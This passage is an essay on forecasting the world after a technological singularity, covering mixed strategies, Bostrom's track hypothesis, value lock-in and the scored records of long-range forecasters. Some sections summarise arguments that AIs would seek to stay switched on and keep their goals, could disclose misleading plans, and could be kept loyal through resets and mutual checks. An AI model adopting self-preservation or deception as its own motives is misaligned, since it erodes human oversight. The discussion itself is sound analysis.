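Someone who wants to surprise an opponent can toss a coin instead of trying to out-calculate them. In the game of matching pennies, Ana and Ben each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails. Ana wins a dollar from Ben if the pennies match and loses a dollar to him if they don't.

If Ben discovers that Ana chooses heads 60% of the time, he can always choose tails and win an average of 20 cents per round. If she tosses her coin fairly, he can't gain an advantage. Game theorists call choosing at random with fixed probabilities a mixed strategy. When both players choose each side half the time, neither can do better by changing, which is called a Nash equilibrium.

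Even a superintelligence can't beat Ana at this game if her randomness is good enough. It can predict her strategy exactly, but that doesn't help it guess her next move.

Having more options makes surprise more effective. Scriven imagined a country whose missile defences have a 75% chance of protecting a city if they are all concentrated there. If the enemy chooses between two cities at random, the defenders have to guess which one to protect, and their chance of success falls to 37.5%. If the enemy chooses among five, it falls to 15%. New technology after a singularity would probably create many more options for attackers, traders and negotiators.

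There is good evidence that skill makes people better at mixing their choices. Romain Gauriot, Lionel Page and John Wooders studied nearly half a million serves by professional tennis players. A player who mixes left and right serves correctly should win the same share of points with each, because otherwise the player could win more by using the better serve more often. Higher-ranked players came closer to this pattern. This gave their opponents less to exploit, but it also meant that a statistician could use the theory to predict the players' winning rates more accurately.

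### Rational players who never learn

Ana and Ben can find the equilibrium because each knows what the other gains or loses from each result. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) replaced the dollar with different prizes. Ben buys Ana an ice cream if both pennies show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. If the pennies don't match, Ana buys Ben either a coke or a bag of chips. Now neither knows how much the other likes each prize.

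Suppose Ben has recently been alternating between heads and tails, so Ana expects tails next and chooses tails to match him. If Ben is good at predicting Ana, he will expect this and choose heads, and her forecast will be wrong. For both to predict well, at least one of them has to choose at random.

A perfectly rational player randomizes only when both options are equally good. Given what has happened so far, that is true only if the player's tastes and forecast happen to balance exactly. If their tastes could have taken any value in a continuous range, the chance of this is zero. The players therefore almost always pick one side for certain, and at least one of them is predicting badly.

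This simple version assumes that the players care only about the current round. Foster and Young's theorem also covers players who plan ahead. It applies when:

- two players repeat the same game forever, and their interests are almost exactly opposed;
- every equilibrium of the original game requires both to use all their options some of the time;
- small random differences in payoffs are drawn once, and each player knows only their own;
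- both are perfectly rational, give later rounds less weight than earlier ones, and learn about each other only from past moves.

If the random differences are small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, in Foster and Young's sense that the average squared error of that player's forecasts doesn't shrink to zero. This holds for any method of learning, so replacing both players with superintelligences would not help.

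They also extend the result to any finite game with normally distributed random differences in payoffs. For these games, they prove only that the probability of failure is above zero, and it could be tiny.

The assumptions leave open several ways to predict rational agents. Foster and Young cite work by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showing that players do learn if their initial beliefs give at least a small probability to the other player's actual strategy. That condition is hard to meet in games like this one, but AIs with similar designs could meet it more easily. An outside observer might also see stable averages, such as how often each player chooses heads, while the players keep mispredicting each other's next move.

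The theorem doesn't strictly apply to a treaty or war that happens only once. Forecasters have no long history of such an event to learn from, but they may have other evidence, such as leaked documents, stated plans or an AI's code. The same difficulty can still arise whenever acting on a forecast gives an opponent a reason to do something else. The theorem also doesn't rule out useful forecasts, since errors can stay above zero and still be smaller than those of a simple baseline.

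### When cleverer agents are easier to foresee

Unlike matching pennies, which rewards surprise, many situations reward being predictable. Two drivers approaching each other both want to know which side of the road the other will use, and greater intelligence wouldn't give either a reason to swerve unexpectedly.

David Gill and Victoria Prowse tested how intelligence affects play in a game where people chose numbers from 0 to 100 and the winner was whoever came closest to 70% of the average. Someone who expects an average of 50 should choose about 35. If everyone reasons that way, the best choice is about 24, and it approaches 0 as they repeat the reasoning. Players with higher scores on Raven's matrices chose numbers closer to 0 and reached it more often over repeated rounds. We could predict perfectly rational players just by solving the game, but to predict ordinary people we also have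 to guess where their reasoning stops.

The more intelligent players also adjusted to their opponents' intelligence, which suggests that enhancing only some people could make a population harder to predict. A clever player facing both enhanced and ordinary people has to estimate how many there are of each, and so does anyone forecasting that player's choice.

Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos found something similar in games where two players could repeatedly cooperate or betray each other. Groups of more intelligent people came to cooperate more as the games went on. Two players who have settled into steady cooperation are easy to forecast, even without a signed agreement.

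If we know people's incentives, we can sometimes predict how they will react to a forecast. Grofman (1974), in *Rational choice models and self-fulfilling and self-defeating prophecies*, argues that if people maximise their expected benefit, a model of their choices can include the effects of forecasts and still predict those choices probabilistically. The predictions are only as good as our knowledge of what people want.

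Financial markets show both effects. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 patterns that academic papers had used to predict returns on American shares. Compared with the original data, returns from trading on these patterns were 26% lower in the period between the end of that data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. The first fall was probably due in part to some patterns being flukes. Much of the further fall probably came from investors who read the papers and traded on the patterns, which reduced the returns. Skilled traders therefore make future returns harder to predict. But they also keep the prices of the same share on two exchanges almost equal, because they can profit from any gap.

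A society can change quickly and still be foreseeable if people's plans fit together. *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017) explains the economist Friedrich Hayek's view that an economy is in equilibrium when everyone can carry out their chosen plans at the same time, even if the economy is changing. If a factory plans to make a million robots next year and its customers plan to buy a million, both can foresee next year's sales well, however new the robots are.

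AIs might be better than people at making their plans compatible with each other's. They could exchange detailed models of the world, let others inspect their code, or sign contracts that software carries out automatically. Enhanced people could check more of these commitments than ordinary people can. But an AI that benefits from surprising others has a reason to disclose a misleading plan. And a commitment is useful for forecasting 2065 only if it also binds the AI's successors.

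If governments and AIs had made binding agreements about ownership by 2060, the enhanced woman could forecast who would own most of the world's wealth in 2065 by studying the agreements and how well they were enforced. If they were still competing for control, each would have reason to hide its plans, and greater intelligence would also make all of them better at hiding those plans. A single controlling power would have no equals whose plans it had to predict, but outsiders would still need to know what it wanted.

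## What goals and physical limits would settle in advance

Outsiders who knew what a controlling power wanted could perhaps forecast a great deal, because a power that can rearrange almost anything leaves little to chance. A river's course depends on rain and rock until engineers build a canal, and then it depends on their plan. This predictability is probably the best reason to think people could foresee the world after a singularity. If a civilisation is powerful enough, we can ask what it wants and what physics allows, without having to predict most of the steps it takes to get there.

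### Bostrom's tracks

Bostrom made this argument in his 1998 commentary on Vinge. In outline:

1. People will create the first superintelligences or become them, so people can influence what they value.
2. A superintelligence will not change its most fundamental values.
3. Its technology will let it make the world conform to those values.
4. To predict the post-singularity world, we therefore mainly need to know what the creators of superintelligence will value.

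Bostrom suggested listing the values that many of the most influential people might plausibly hold when the first superintelligence appears. Each value defines an end state in which matter is arranged to contain as much as possible of whatever is valued. He called these end states attractors because events would approach them from many starting points. The future would then contain a few "tracks", and once events were on one, they would continue to its end. He called this the track hypothesis.

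If the hypothesis is right, forecasters can ignore most inventions and elections along the way. But Bostrom warned that they might know the general course of the future and still know little else about it. For example, it might be very hard to work out which physical structure contains the most pleasure, and just as hard to imagine living in it.

He also accepted that a superintelligence's creators might give it unintended values. He thought it could have any purpose, such as turning the universe into park benches, though he found it hard to see why anyone would build one with that purpose.

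Such mistakes now look more likely than they did in 1998, because developers train AIs instead of writing their goals down. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, summarises an argument from a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that we can predict little about what a mind will want in other circumstances from the data it was trained on. If they are right, we can't infer an AI's values from its creators' values, and a forecaster would have to study the AI itself.

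*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that current AIs have acquired preferences but no inherent values, because they don't have to keep themselves alive as organisms do. If so, forecasters should look at what the users want. Millions of users want different things, so this is harder than it would be if a few users gave consistent orders.

### What almost every goal requires

Some forecasts hold in nearly every possible future. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, and Bostrom later, that agents with very different final goals would share certain intermediate aims, namely staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged, improving their thinking and technology, and acquiring resources. An AI that wants to cure diseases and an AI that wants to prove theorems both need computers and electricity, and neither can succeed if someone switches it off. MacAskill argues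 in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, that staying in power similarly helps people protect whatever they value.

The table shows what a forecaster could infer about 2065 from four possible dominant values.

| Dominant value | More power stations and computers than today | Humans own most of the world's wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Human prosperity | Yes | Probably |
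| Pleasure in any kind of mind | Yes | Probably not, if computers can produce pleasure more cheaply than brains |
| The glory of one state | Yes | Depends on who controls the state |
| Undisturbed nature | Perhaps not | Unclear |

Someone could be confident about the middle column without knowing which of the first three values would win. Bostrom's forecasts of space colonisation and economically rational competitors work the same way. Competing AIs would look for the cheapest supplier of computer chips, whatever they planned to use them for. In *The Future of Humanity*, he writes that expansion through space might look very simple from outside, like a sphere growing evenly in all directions. The kinds of lives inside the sphere would depend on how the expansion began and developed.

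But not every goal leads to unlimited expansion. An AI whose only goal is to prove one theorem within a week would gain nothing from acquiring another galaxy. Nielsen doubted that very intelligent beings would necessarily want to dominate others, and pointed out that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. He added that humans and bacteria can both be considered dominant because they occupy such different niches.

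If everyone wants the same resources, we can predict that they will compete, but not who will win. Shared goals are therefore more useful for predicting how much energy a civilisation will use than for predicting who will own its power stations.

### Ruling futures out

Nielsen's approach was to work out what can't happen. He objected to people who assume that everything physics allows will become possible and conclude there is no point in thinking further. Even if that assumption were right, he replied, we would still have to find out what physics allows.

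One limit is the speed of light. Physicists are confident that no signal can travel faster, partly because such a signal could be used to send messages into the past. Nothing done on Earth in 2040 can therefore affect anything more than 25 light years away by 2065. Only a few hundred of the galaxy's stars are that close, out of at least a hundred billion. People on Earth in 2065 could have heard from an expedition that left in 2040 only about places within 12.5 light years, because the news would need as long to come back. Even if Bostrom is right about the growing sphere, nearly everything that matters to people in 2065 will still be in the solar system.

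Heat limits how long very fast growth can last. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much from the sun. If energy use doubled every three months, as output might in Hanson's next period of growth, it would equal the absorbed sunlight after 12.6 doublings, or just over three years. The Earth would then have to get rid of twice as much heat as now, and its surface would warm to roughly 70°C. Moving industry into space would postpone the problem, but after 44 doublings, or eleven years, the economy would need the sun's entire output. We can therefore forecast that growth this fast would have to slow within about a decade, unless output came to depend much less on energy.

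A third limit applies to computing. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information takes at least

energy = k × T × ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. If thinking like a human takes 10^15 operations a second, and each erases 100 bits, a computer would need at least 0.0003 watts to do it. Humanity's present energy use would be enough for about 70 million billion such computers. This limit hardly narrows down what 2065 might be like, and engineers could get below it by designing computers that avoid erasing information.

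Mathematics also sets limits. Nielsen mentions Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of a huge circuit from a much shorter description of it. Computer scientists have proved that no efficient general method exists. If each extra symbol in the description doubled the work, a computer a billion times as fast could handle only about 30 more symbols in the same time.

Enhanced people could probably work out further limits from existing knowledge. Physicists did this in 1982, when they used facts from the 1920s to prove that no machine can perfectly copy unknown quantum states.

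But Nielsen was unsure whether such limits would reveal much about social, political and economic institutions. The laws of physics allow humans to own most of the world's wealth in 2065, or none of it.

### Making values last

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI would make it possible to settle which values dominate and keep them in place for millions of years. They call a feature of the future locked in if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before some date and much less uncertain afterwards. By this definition, lock-in always makes something more predictable. But they define uncertainty by the probabilities an extremely well-informed observer would assign, so ordinary people could live through a lock-in without realising that anything had become more certain.

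An institution that wanted its values to last would first have to preserve them. Writing leaves many cases open, and we can't ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about embryo selection. An institution with AGI could store whole minds that understood its values, consult them about new cases, and keep copies of them in different places. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of being corrupted in a given century, the chance that at least two of three copies would be corrupted is about 1 in 3,400. The chance that at least three of five would be corrupted is about 1 in 100,000.

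The institution would also have to keep its AIs loyal, even though learning about the world might change their goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest often resetting the AIs to an earlier state, having less-informed copies check better-informed ones, and taking majority votes. If some philosophical argument kept changing the AIs' values, the institution could avoid exposing them to it. An extremely cautious institution could stop technological progress altogether.

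Finally, it would have to prevent rivals from overthrowing it. If it already had overwhelming military and economic power, it could assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting computing power probably at least equal to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour, so watching one person all year would have cost about $88,000. The price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. Two decades at those rates would cut the annual cost to between $1 and $2,400.

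Finnveden and colleagues are more confident about storing values and defeating rivals than about preventing AIs' goals from drifting. They argue that lock-in is feasible, but not that it is likely.

Lock-in would help a forecaster by making change less likely. If a country's property law has a 5% chance of changing fundamentally each year, it has a 28% chance of lasting from 2040 to 2065. If lock-in reduced the yearly risk to 0.1%, that chance would be 98%. The expected Brier score of a forecast that gave the correct probability would improve from 0.20 to 0.02.

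Values could also become locked in without anyone planning it. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) modelled how a society's norms might change when people use AI frequently, and they warn that such lock-in may occur if AI does not adapt as those norms change. For example, if most people took advice from AIs that still had the attitudes of 2030, those attitudes might last longer than they otherwise would.

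### Before the wheel stops

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson (2022) criticised a similar argument in MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He pointed out that immortality does not make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive everyone in them, yet their values often change a lot. Software doesn't age either, but programmers keep changing it, and it gradually stops working well.

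Hanson is right that immortality isn't enough. But software is a better counterexample than firms and nations. Those depend on people, and Finnveden and colleagues propose replacing those people with AIs that the institution can reset. An exact copy of an old program, however, can become useless when everything around it changes. An institution that kept its AIs the same might have this problem, and it could be tempted to solve it by preventing the world from changing.

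MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is wildly unpredictable while it spins but always leaves the ball in one slot. This is a reasonable answer to people who say that nothing has ever lasted, but a forecast for 2065 also depends on when the wheel stops. If society has a 1% chance each year of entering a permanently stable state, it has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 years, 63% within a century, and almost 100% within a thousand years. History might be least predictable in the decades after a singularity.

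MacAskill, one of the leading advocates of the argument, expects the variance in how valuable the future could be to fall by about a third this century. That would reduce the standard deviation by only 18%, so he expects most of the uncertainty to remain in 2100.

Fast change might, however, make lock-in happen sooner. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if AGI sped up wars and shifts in power, people might need far more stable institutions to live out their lives safely. MacAskill adds that a government could secure its power forever in stages, using ten secure years to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

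Whether such a process could last depends on how fast the risk falls. If each stage had a 10% chance of failing, the government would have a 35% chance of surviving ten stages and would almost certainly fail eventually. If the risk started at 10% and halved at every stage, the government would have an 81% chance of never failing.

### Futures that nobody chose

The track hypothesis also assumes that somebody's values direct events. Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Center for the Governance of AI, questions this in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, which describes an "evolutionary future" in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land, so their populations grew and they tended to win fights over territory. Over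 thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer, though nobody had chosen this for humanity.

A future that nobody chose can still be predictable. Someone who knew how many people an acre of wheat could feed might have foreseen that farming would spread, without knowing what the farmers wanted. A forecaster would need to know which traits help groups win, rather than what their goals are. But Assadi notes that competition has less time to select the best practices when technology changes quickly, as it would after a singularity. So the winners would be easiest to predict once technology had stopped changing.

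Digital minds might evolve much faster than farming societies did because they could easily be copied. If one kind of AI worker started at 1% of the total and its numbers grew 10% more each month than those of its competitors, it would make up half of all AI workers after about four years. If these AIs spread because they cared only about work, they could change the civilisation's values well before 2065.

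Assadi thinks that a world government, strong cooperation between independent powers, or a strong advantage for defenders could prevent such an outcome. If at least one of them is necessary, then

chance of an evolutionary future ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation) × P(no strong defensive advantage),

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have also failed. If all three are 50%, the chance is at least 12.5%. To get it below 1% with equal probabilities, each has to be below 22%. Anyone who forecasts 2065 entirely from what its rulers will want should be able to explain why they are that confident.

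Control might also stay divided without leading to an evolutionary future. If defence were much easier than attack, each power could keep its territory and follow its own values. A forecaster would then have to know each power's values, but could be confident about the borders. MacAskill thinks whole star systems might be easy to defend, so whoever claimed them first could keep them indefinitely. On Earth, periods that favoured defenders have always ended, including those of castles and trenches.

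Binding commitments could also make divided powers more predictable. For example, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a country could irrevocably commit itself to retaliate against weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating would harm the country. Enforcing a treaty between rivals would be harder, because both sides would have to trust the software used to enforce it. A 2015 programming contest asked entrants to write harmless-looking inspection software that would help one side cheat on an imaginary nuclear disarmament treaty. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead.

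### Wanting something else afterwards

Even if one group gained control, enhancement might change what its members wanted. Bostrom expects that drugs and other technologies could let people reshape their personalities, romantic attachments and moral character. If the people in charge keep changing themselves in these ways, a forecaster can't assume that their goals will stay the same.

Enhanced humans might not be able to predict their own values either. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that people can't know the feel of until they have them, and that change what people care about. Her examples include becoming a parent and becoming a vampire. If all your friends have become vampires and love it, their enthusiasm shows that vampires like being vampires. But it doesn't show that you should become one, because your present self may not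 want what a vampire wants.

An enhancement that greatly changed someone's mind could have both effects. A woman in 2039 might value her privacy and her house, and so expect to defend private property for the rest of her life. If she then got an implant that let her share memories and feelings with thousands of other people, by 2060 she might no longer understand why anyone would want to own a house alone. If enough voters changed in the same way, a forecast of who would own the world's wealth in 2065 could be badly wrong, even if it was based on what they had sincerely said in 2039.

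Ordinary people already underestimate how much they will change. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported in 2013 that people of all ages said they had changed more in the past decade than they expected to in the next one. In one of their studies, people would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while others would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier. Participants may have remembered changing more than they did, but the bias seems to be common.

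However, a forecaster doesn't need to know what an experience feels like. Once a thousand people had used an implant for five years, a survey of them could show how it tends to change people's politics, though the first users would have no such evidence.

Enhancement could also make people more predictable. MacAskill suggests that people might use it to make their beliefs permanent. Religious zealots could make themselves unable to doubt their faith, or party members unable to leave their party, and others might follow because of social pressure. Such a population would be very easy to forecast, at least on the questions it could no longer reconsider.

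### Steering without foreseeing

A thermostat can keep a room at 20°C without a weather forecast, because it only has to measure the temperature and respond. A powerful institution could keep its laws in place in much the same way, by noticing threats and dealing with them as they arose. Much of a locked-in world's predictability would come from this kind of control, which doesn't require good long-range forecasts. MacAskill also expects advanced AI to forecast further ahead, so that rulers would seldom lose power by mistake, and he may be right.

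Assadi notes that to choose a good future, humanity would need to know a great deal about the long-run consequences of its actions and be able to coordinate those actions. Rulers could keep a property law unchanged for fifty years and still be surprised by its effects on their economy.

People without control over the future might predict it well and still be unable to improve it. A prisoner, for example, can often predict next Tuesday's dinner more accurately than a free person can. According to MacAskill, a dictator with AGI might not even need to watch the population, because the regime could design new people and AIs who would support it. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Its rulers could follow the rule "Avoid all change", which would make the future easy to forecast.

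Outsiders would still have to find out what the rulers wanted, and even a dictator could change their mind and give up power. If enhanced humans were in charge, some of their forecasts would be statements of what they planned to do, but under AI rule they would be outsiders like everyone else.

A society could also lock in a way of making decisions without locking in the decisions. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of an institution that only a few approved processes, such as democratic votes, could change. In 2060, a forecaster in such a society might be almost certain that it would vote in 2064 on whether AIs could own property, but very unsure of the result. That forecaster would know less about 2065 than someone under a permanent dictatorship, because the voters could still change the law.

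## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Predicting in 2040 how people will vote in 2064 means forecasting 24 years ahead, and researchers have scored few forecasts of that length. Luke Muehlhauser looked for such records for the foundation Open Philanthropy and found it hard to learn much from them (*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, 2019). Most forecasters had given no probabilities, and hardly anyone had recorded what a simpler method would have predicted. Many forecasts were also too vague to check. In 1964, for example, a group of experts expected a central data store with "wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991, but "wide access" could mean a few thousand users or as many as the modern internet has.

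### Bombs and borders

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) avoided most of these problems. In 1988, 13 people gave the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a slightly different list and also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. The researchers could score the last of these forecasts in 2022.

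Some of the forecasters were specialists on the subject, and the rest were well-educated generalists. The table compares their Brier scores with those of two baselines. The first is a forecast of no change in every case. The second sets the probability of change in every case to the share of cases that did change in that period, which nobody could have known beforehand.

| Subject | Years ahead | Specialists | Generalists | True rate of change | "No change" |
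|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

At 10 and 25 years, the specialists beat both baselines on nuclear weapons and on borders. Generalists did equally well on borders, but specialists did better on nuclear weapons. Specialists gave the countries that became nuclear powers within 25 years an average chance of 72%, and the others 9%. Generalists gave them 52% and 13%.

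Accuracy also declined faster on borders than on nuclear weapons. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error was about two-thirds lower than the stronger baseline's at 10 years and still half as large at 25. On borders, their advantage shrank from about a third to about a tenth. If it kept shrinking, the forecast horizon for borders would not be much longer than 25 years. Averaging several people's forecasts helped most for the longest-range forecasts, where Tetlock and colleagues think much of the disagreement between forecasters was random error.

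These results are impressive for people who spent about a minute on each country, but they depend on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so anyone who thought those three were likely to do so did well. The researchers also chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Ownership of the world's wealth also changes slowly in ordinary times, but it might change quickly after a singularity.

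### Reports about the year 2000

Muehlhauser also commissioned a study of a much wider range of subjects, Carie Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). It covered 769 forecasts of ten years or more from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000 by the United Nations, NASA, the Club of Rome and others. Mullins's team could check 435 of them. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened close enough to the predicted date, usually within 30% of the forecast's length. By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) succeeded.

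The success rate hardly depended on how far ahead the forecasts were. It was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years, and 36% for longer ones. The 30% rule allows larger errors on longer forecasts, which may explain why these results seem to contradict Tetlock and colleagues. A ten-year forecast could be three years early or late and still succeed, while a thirty-year forecast could be nine years off. For example, a 1972 forecast said that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, and it reached that level around 2005. The five-year error counts as a success because the forecast was for 28 years ahead, but it would be a failure on a ten-year forecast.

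The subject made more difference. Population forecasts succeeded 41% of the time and technology forecasts 37%, but economic forecasts only 18%. Forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for those based on expert opinion. However, nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report, so they are poor evidence about experts in general. Mullins concluded that every method beat an uninformed guess, but Muehlhauser was not convinced by how she modelled such a guess. Modelling one is difficult because there is no obvious list of the years in which something might be invented.

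Forecasts about computers have been more accurate than most. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. A panel of technologists and futurists later judged about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications correct, but less than about half in every other field (Albright, 2002, *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*). Albright's explanation is that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967 and continued to do so.

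Two other studies found a similar difference. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, had experts assess forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons of 2020. Average accuracy was 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, and forecasts about information technology were significantly more accurate than those about physical equipment. Fye and colleagues (2013) found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, though they could not tell why from their data. They also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while numerical methods were best at predicting when.

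If Albright is right, computing was easy to foresee because a trend lasted and people could extend it without understanding much else. Extending trends would help a forecaster after a singularity only if some trends then were equally steady and had run long enough to notice.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how accurate people are when they simply think about the future and write down what they expect. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction. They were famous for their stories, so he was not selecting people for having made correct predictions.

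Arb Research, a small consultancy, searched 475 files of the three writers' essays, books and interviews, which it estimated to be about a third of their non-fiction. It excluded their stories and any predictions unrelated to technology. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb assumed they looked as far ahead as the same writer's dated predictions did on average. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead. The last two columns show how much the results depend on the unclear cases and near misses.

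| Writer | Correct | Wrong | Unclear or near miss | Share correct, leaving out unclear | Counting unclear as wrong | Counting unclear as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 39% |

Asimov correctly predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would study documents on the screens of their phones, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke predicted in 1949 that robot explorers would be dotted all over Mars by 1983. Heinlein got only one of his 17 difficult, clearly resolved predictions right, and some of his other correct predictions were safe, such as that nobody would travel through time.

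Karnofsky judged the overall record fine. Leech (2022) wrote in Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky has a stake in the answer because he argues that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had told him that nobody can predict such things.

The programmer Dan Luu came to the opposite conclusion. He took futurists from a Wikipedia list, again to avoid choosing people for their successes. By his scoring, the physicist Michio Kaku was right 3% of the time, Kurzweil 7% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. He could not give the others a meaningful percentage because their predictions were too vague, too few or too far in the future. In his view, the futurists failed because they applied a few big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew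 only superficially.

For contrast, Luu looked at people with deep knowledge of one industry. He scored the programmer Steve Yegge at 50%, and thought Microsoft's early leaders had been uncannily accurate about which technologies would matter, though they gave too few dates for him to score them. He admits that he remembered these people because they had done well, which biases the comparison in their favour. His best score, 100%, went to the economist Bryan Caplan, who mostly bet against other people's rash predictions. A perfect record of this kind doesn't necessarily show foresight, since anyone who bets every year that the world will not end will have one for as long as it can be checked.

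### Why a hit rate settles so little

Karnofsky and Luu scored different people, who had made different kinds of claims, and neither had a baseline for comparison. Suppose that 45% of a futurist's predictions come true, which is close to what Asimov and Clarke achieved. If he had given each of them a 90% chance, his Brier score would be

0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45,

far worse than the 0.25 Ana gets by shrugging. If he had given each of them 45%, he would score 0.25, about the same as Ana. But if other people at the time would have given each prediction only a 5% chance, they would have scored 0.41, and his 45% would have been a great improvement on what everyone else believed. The same hit rate is therefore a disgrace, a shrug or a triumph, depending on how confident the futurist was and how surprising his claims were.

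Kahn and Wiener's list shows how this leads to disagreement. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) discusses Albright's assessment of the list. Muehlhauser took "very likely" to mean a probability of 90% to 95% and concluded that the forecasters were grossly overconfident. Karnofsky accepts that they were, but treats this as separate from whether they could make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. That distinction is fair for someone looking for possibilities to prepare for, but it is less help to someone deciding how much to spend on each, who needs to know whether "very likely" means 90% or 45%.

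### Kurzweil's 86 per cent

Kurzweil has the best-known and most disputed record of any forecaster of the singularity. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions from his earlier books. He counted 115 (78%) as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", which by one account meant they were off by only a year or two. The two groups together make up 86% of the predictions.

Other people judged Kurzweil's predictions much less generously. In 2013 and again in 2020, the researcher Stuart Armstrong had volunteers assess predictions from Kurzweil's 1999 book.

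| Who scored | Predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 from several books | 86% correct or essentially correct |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2013 | 172 about 2009 | About as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 105 about 2019 | 52% false, and almost three false or weakly false for every one true or weakly true |
| Luu | A list on Wikipedia | 7% correct |

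Luu checked the list because an article praising Kurzweil's 86% record had cited it, so his 7% and Kurzweil's 86% may be scores for largely different predictions. Scorers also have to decide how to score a technology that exists but few people use. In 2009 people could buy computers that took dictation, but most still typed. Someone who had predicted that dictation would be normal by then could count himself right because the product existed, while a stricter judge would mark him wrong because most people didn't use it.

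The two rounds of volunteer scoring are the most useful part of this record, because they compare ten-year and twenty-year predictions by the same author in the same book. Kurzweil's ten-year predictions were right about as often as they were wrong, but his twenty-year predictions were wrong nearly three times as often as they were right. His method may explain some of the decline, because he expected change to accelerate and so made bolder predictions for 2019 than for 2009.

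Most of Kurzweil's errors came from expecting progress too soon. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would be adding more than a year. According to Luu, the real gain at the time was 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date from 2011 to 2029.

### Too fast, then too slow

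Early forecasts about AI were also too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Anyone who studied such failures would have learned to expect slower progress than the enthusiasts did, and since about 2020 that expectation has led good forecasters to underestimate AI progress.

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict how well AI would do on a set of hard competition mathematics problems ten months later. They expected it to solve about 13%, and it solved 50%. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test, a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made predictions about the greatest risks to humanity. Some questions were about what AI would be able to do by mid-2025. One was on winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad,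 a contest for the world's best school pupils, and three were on scores in standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

| Result that AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Mathematics test score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
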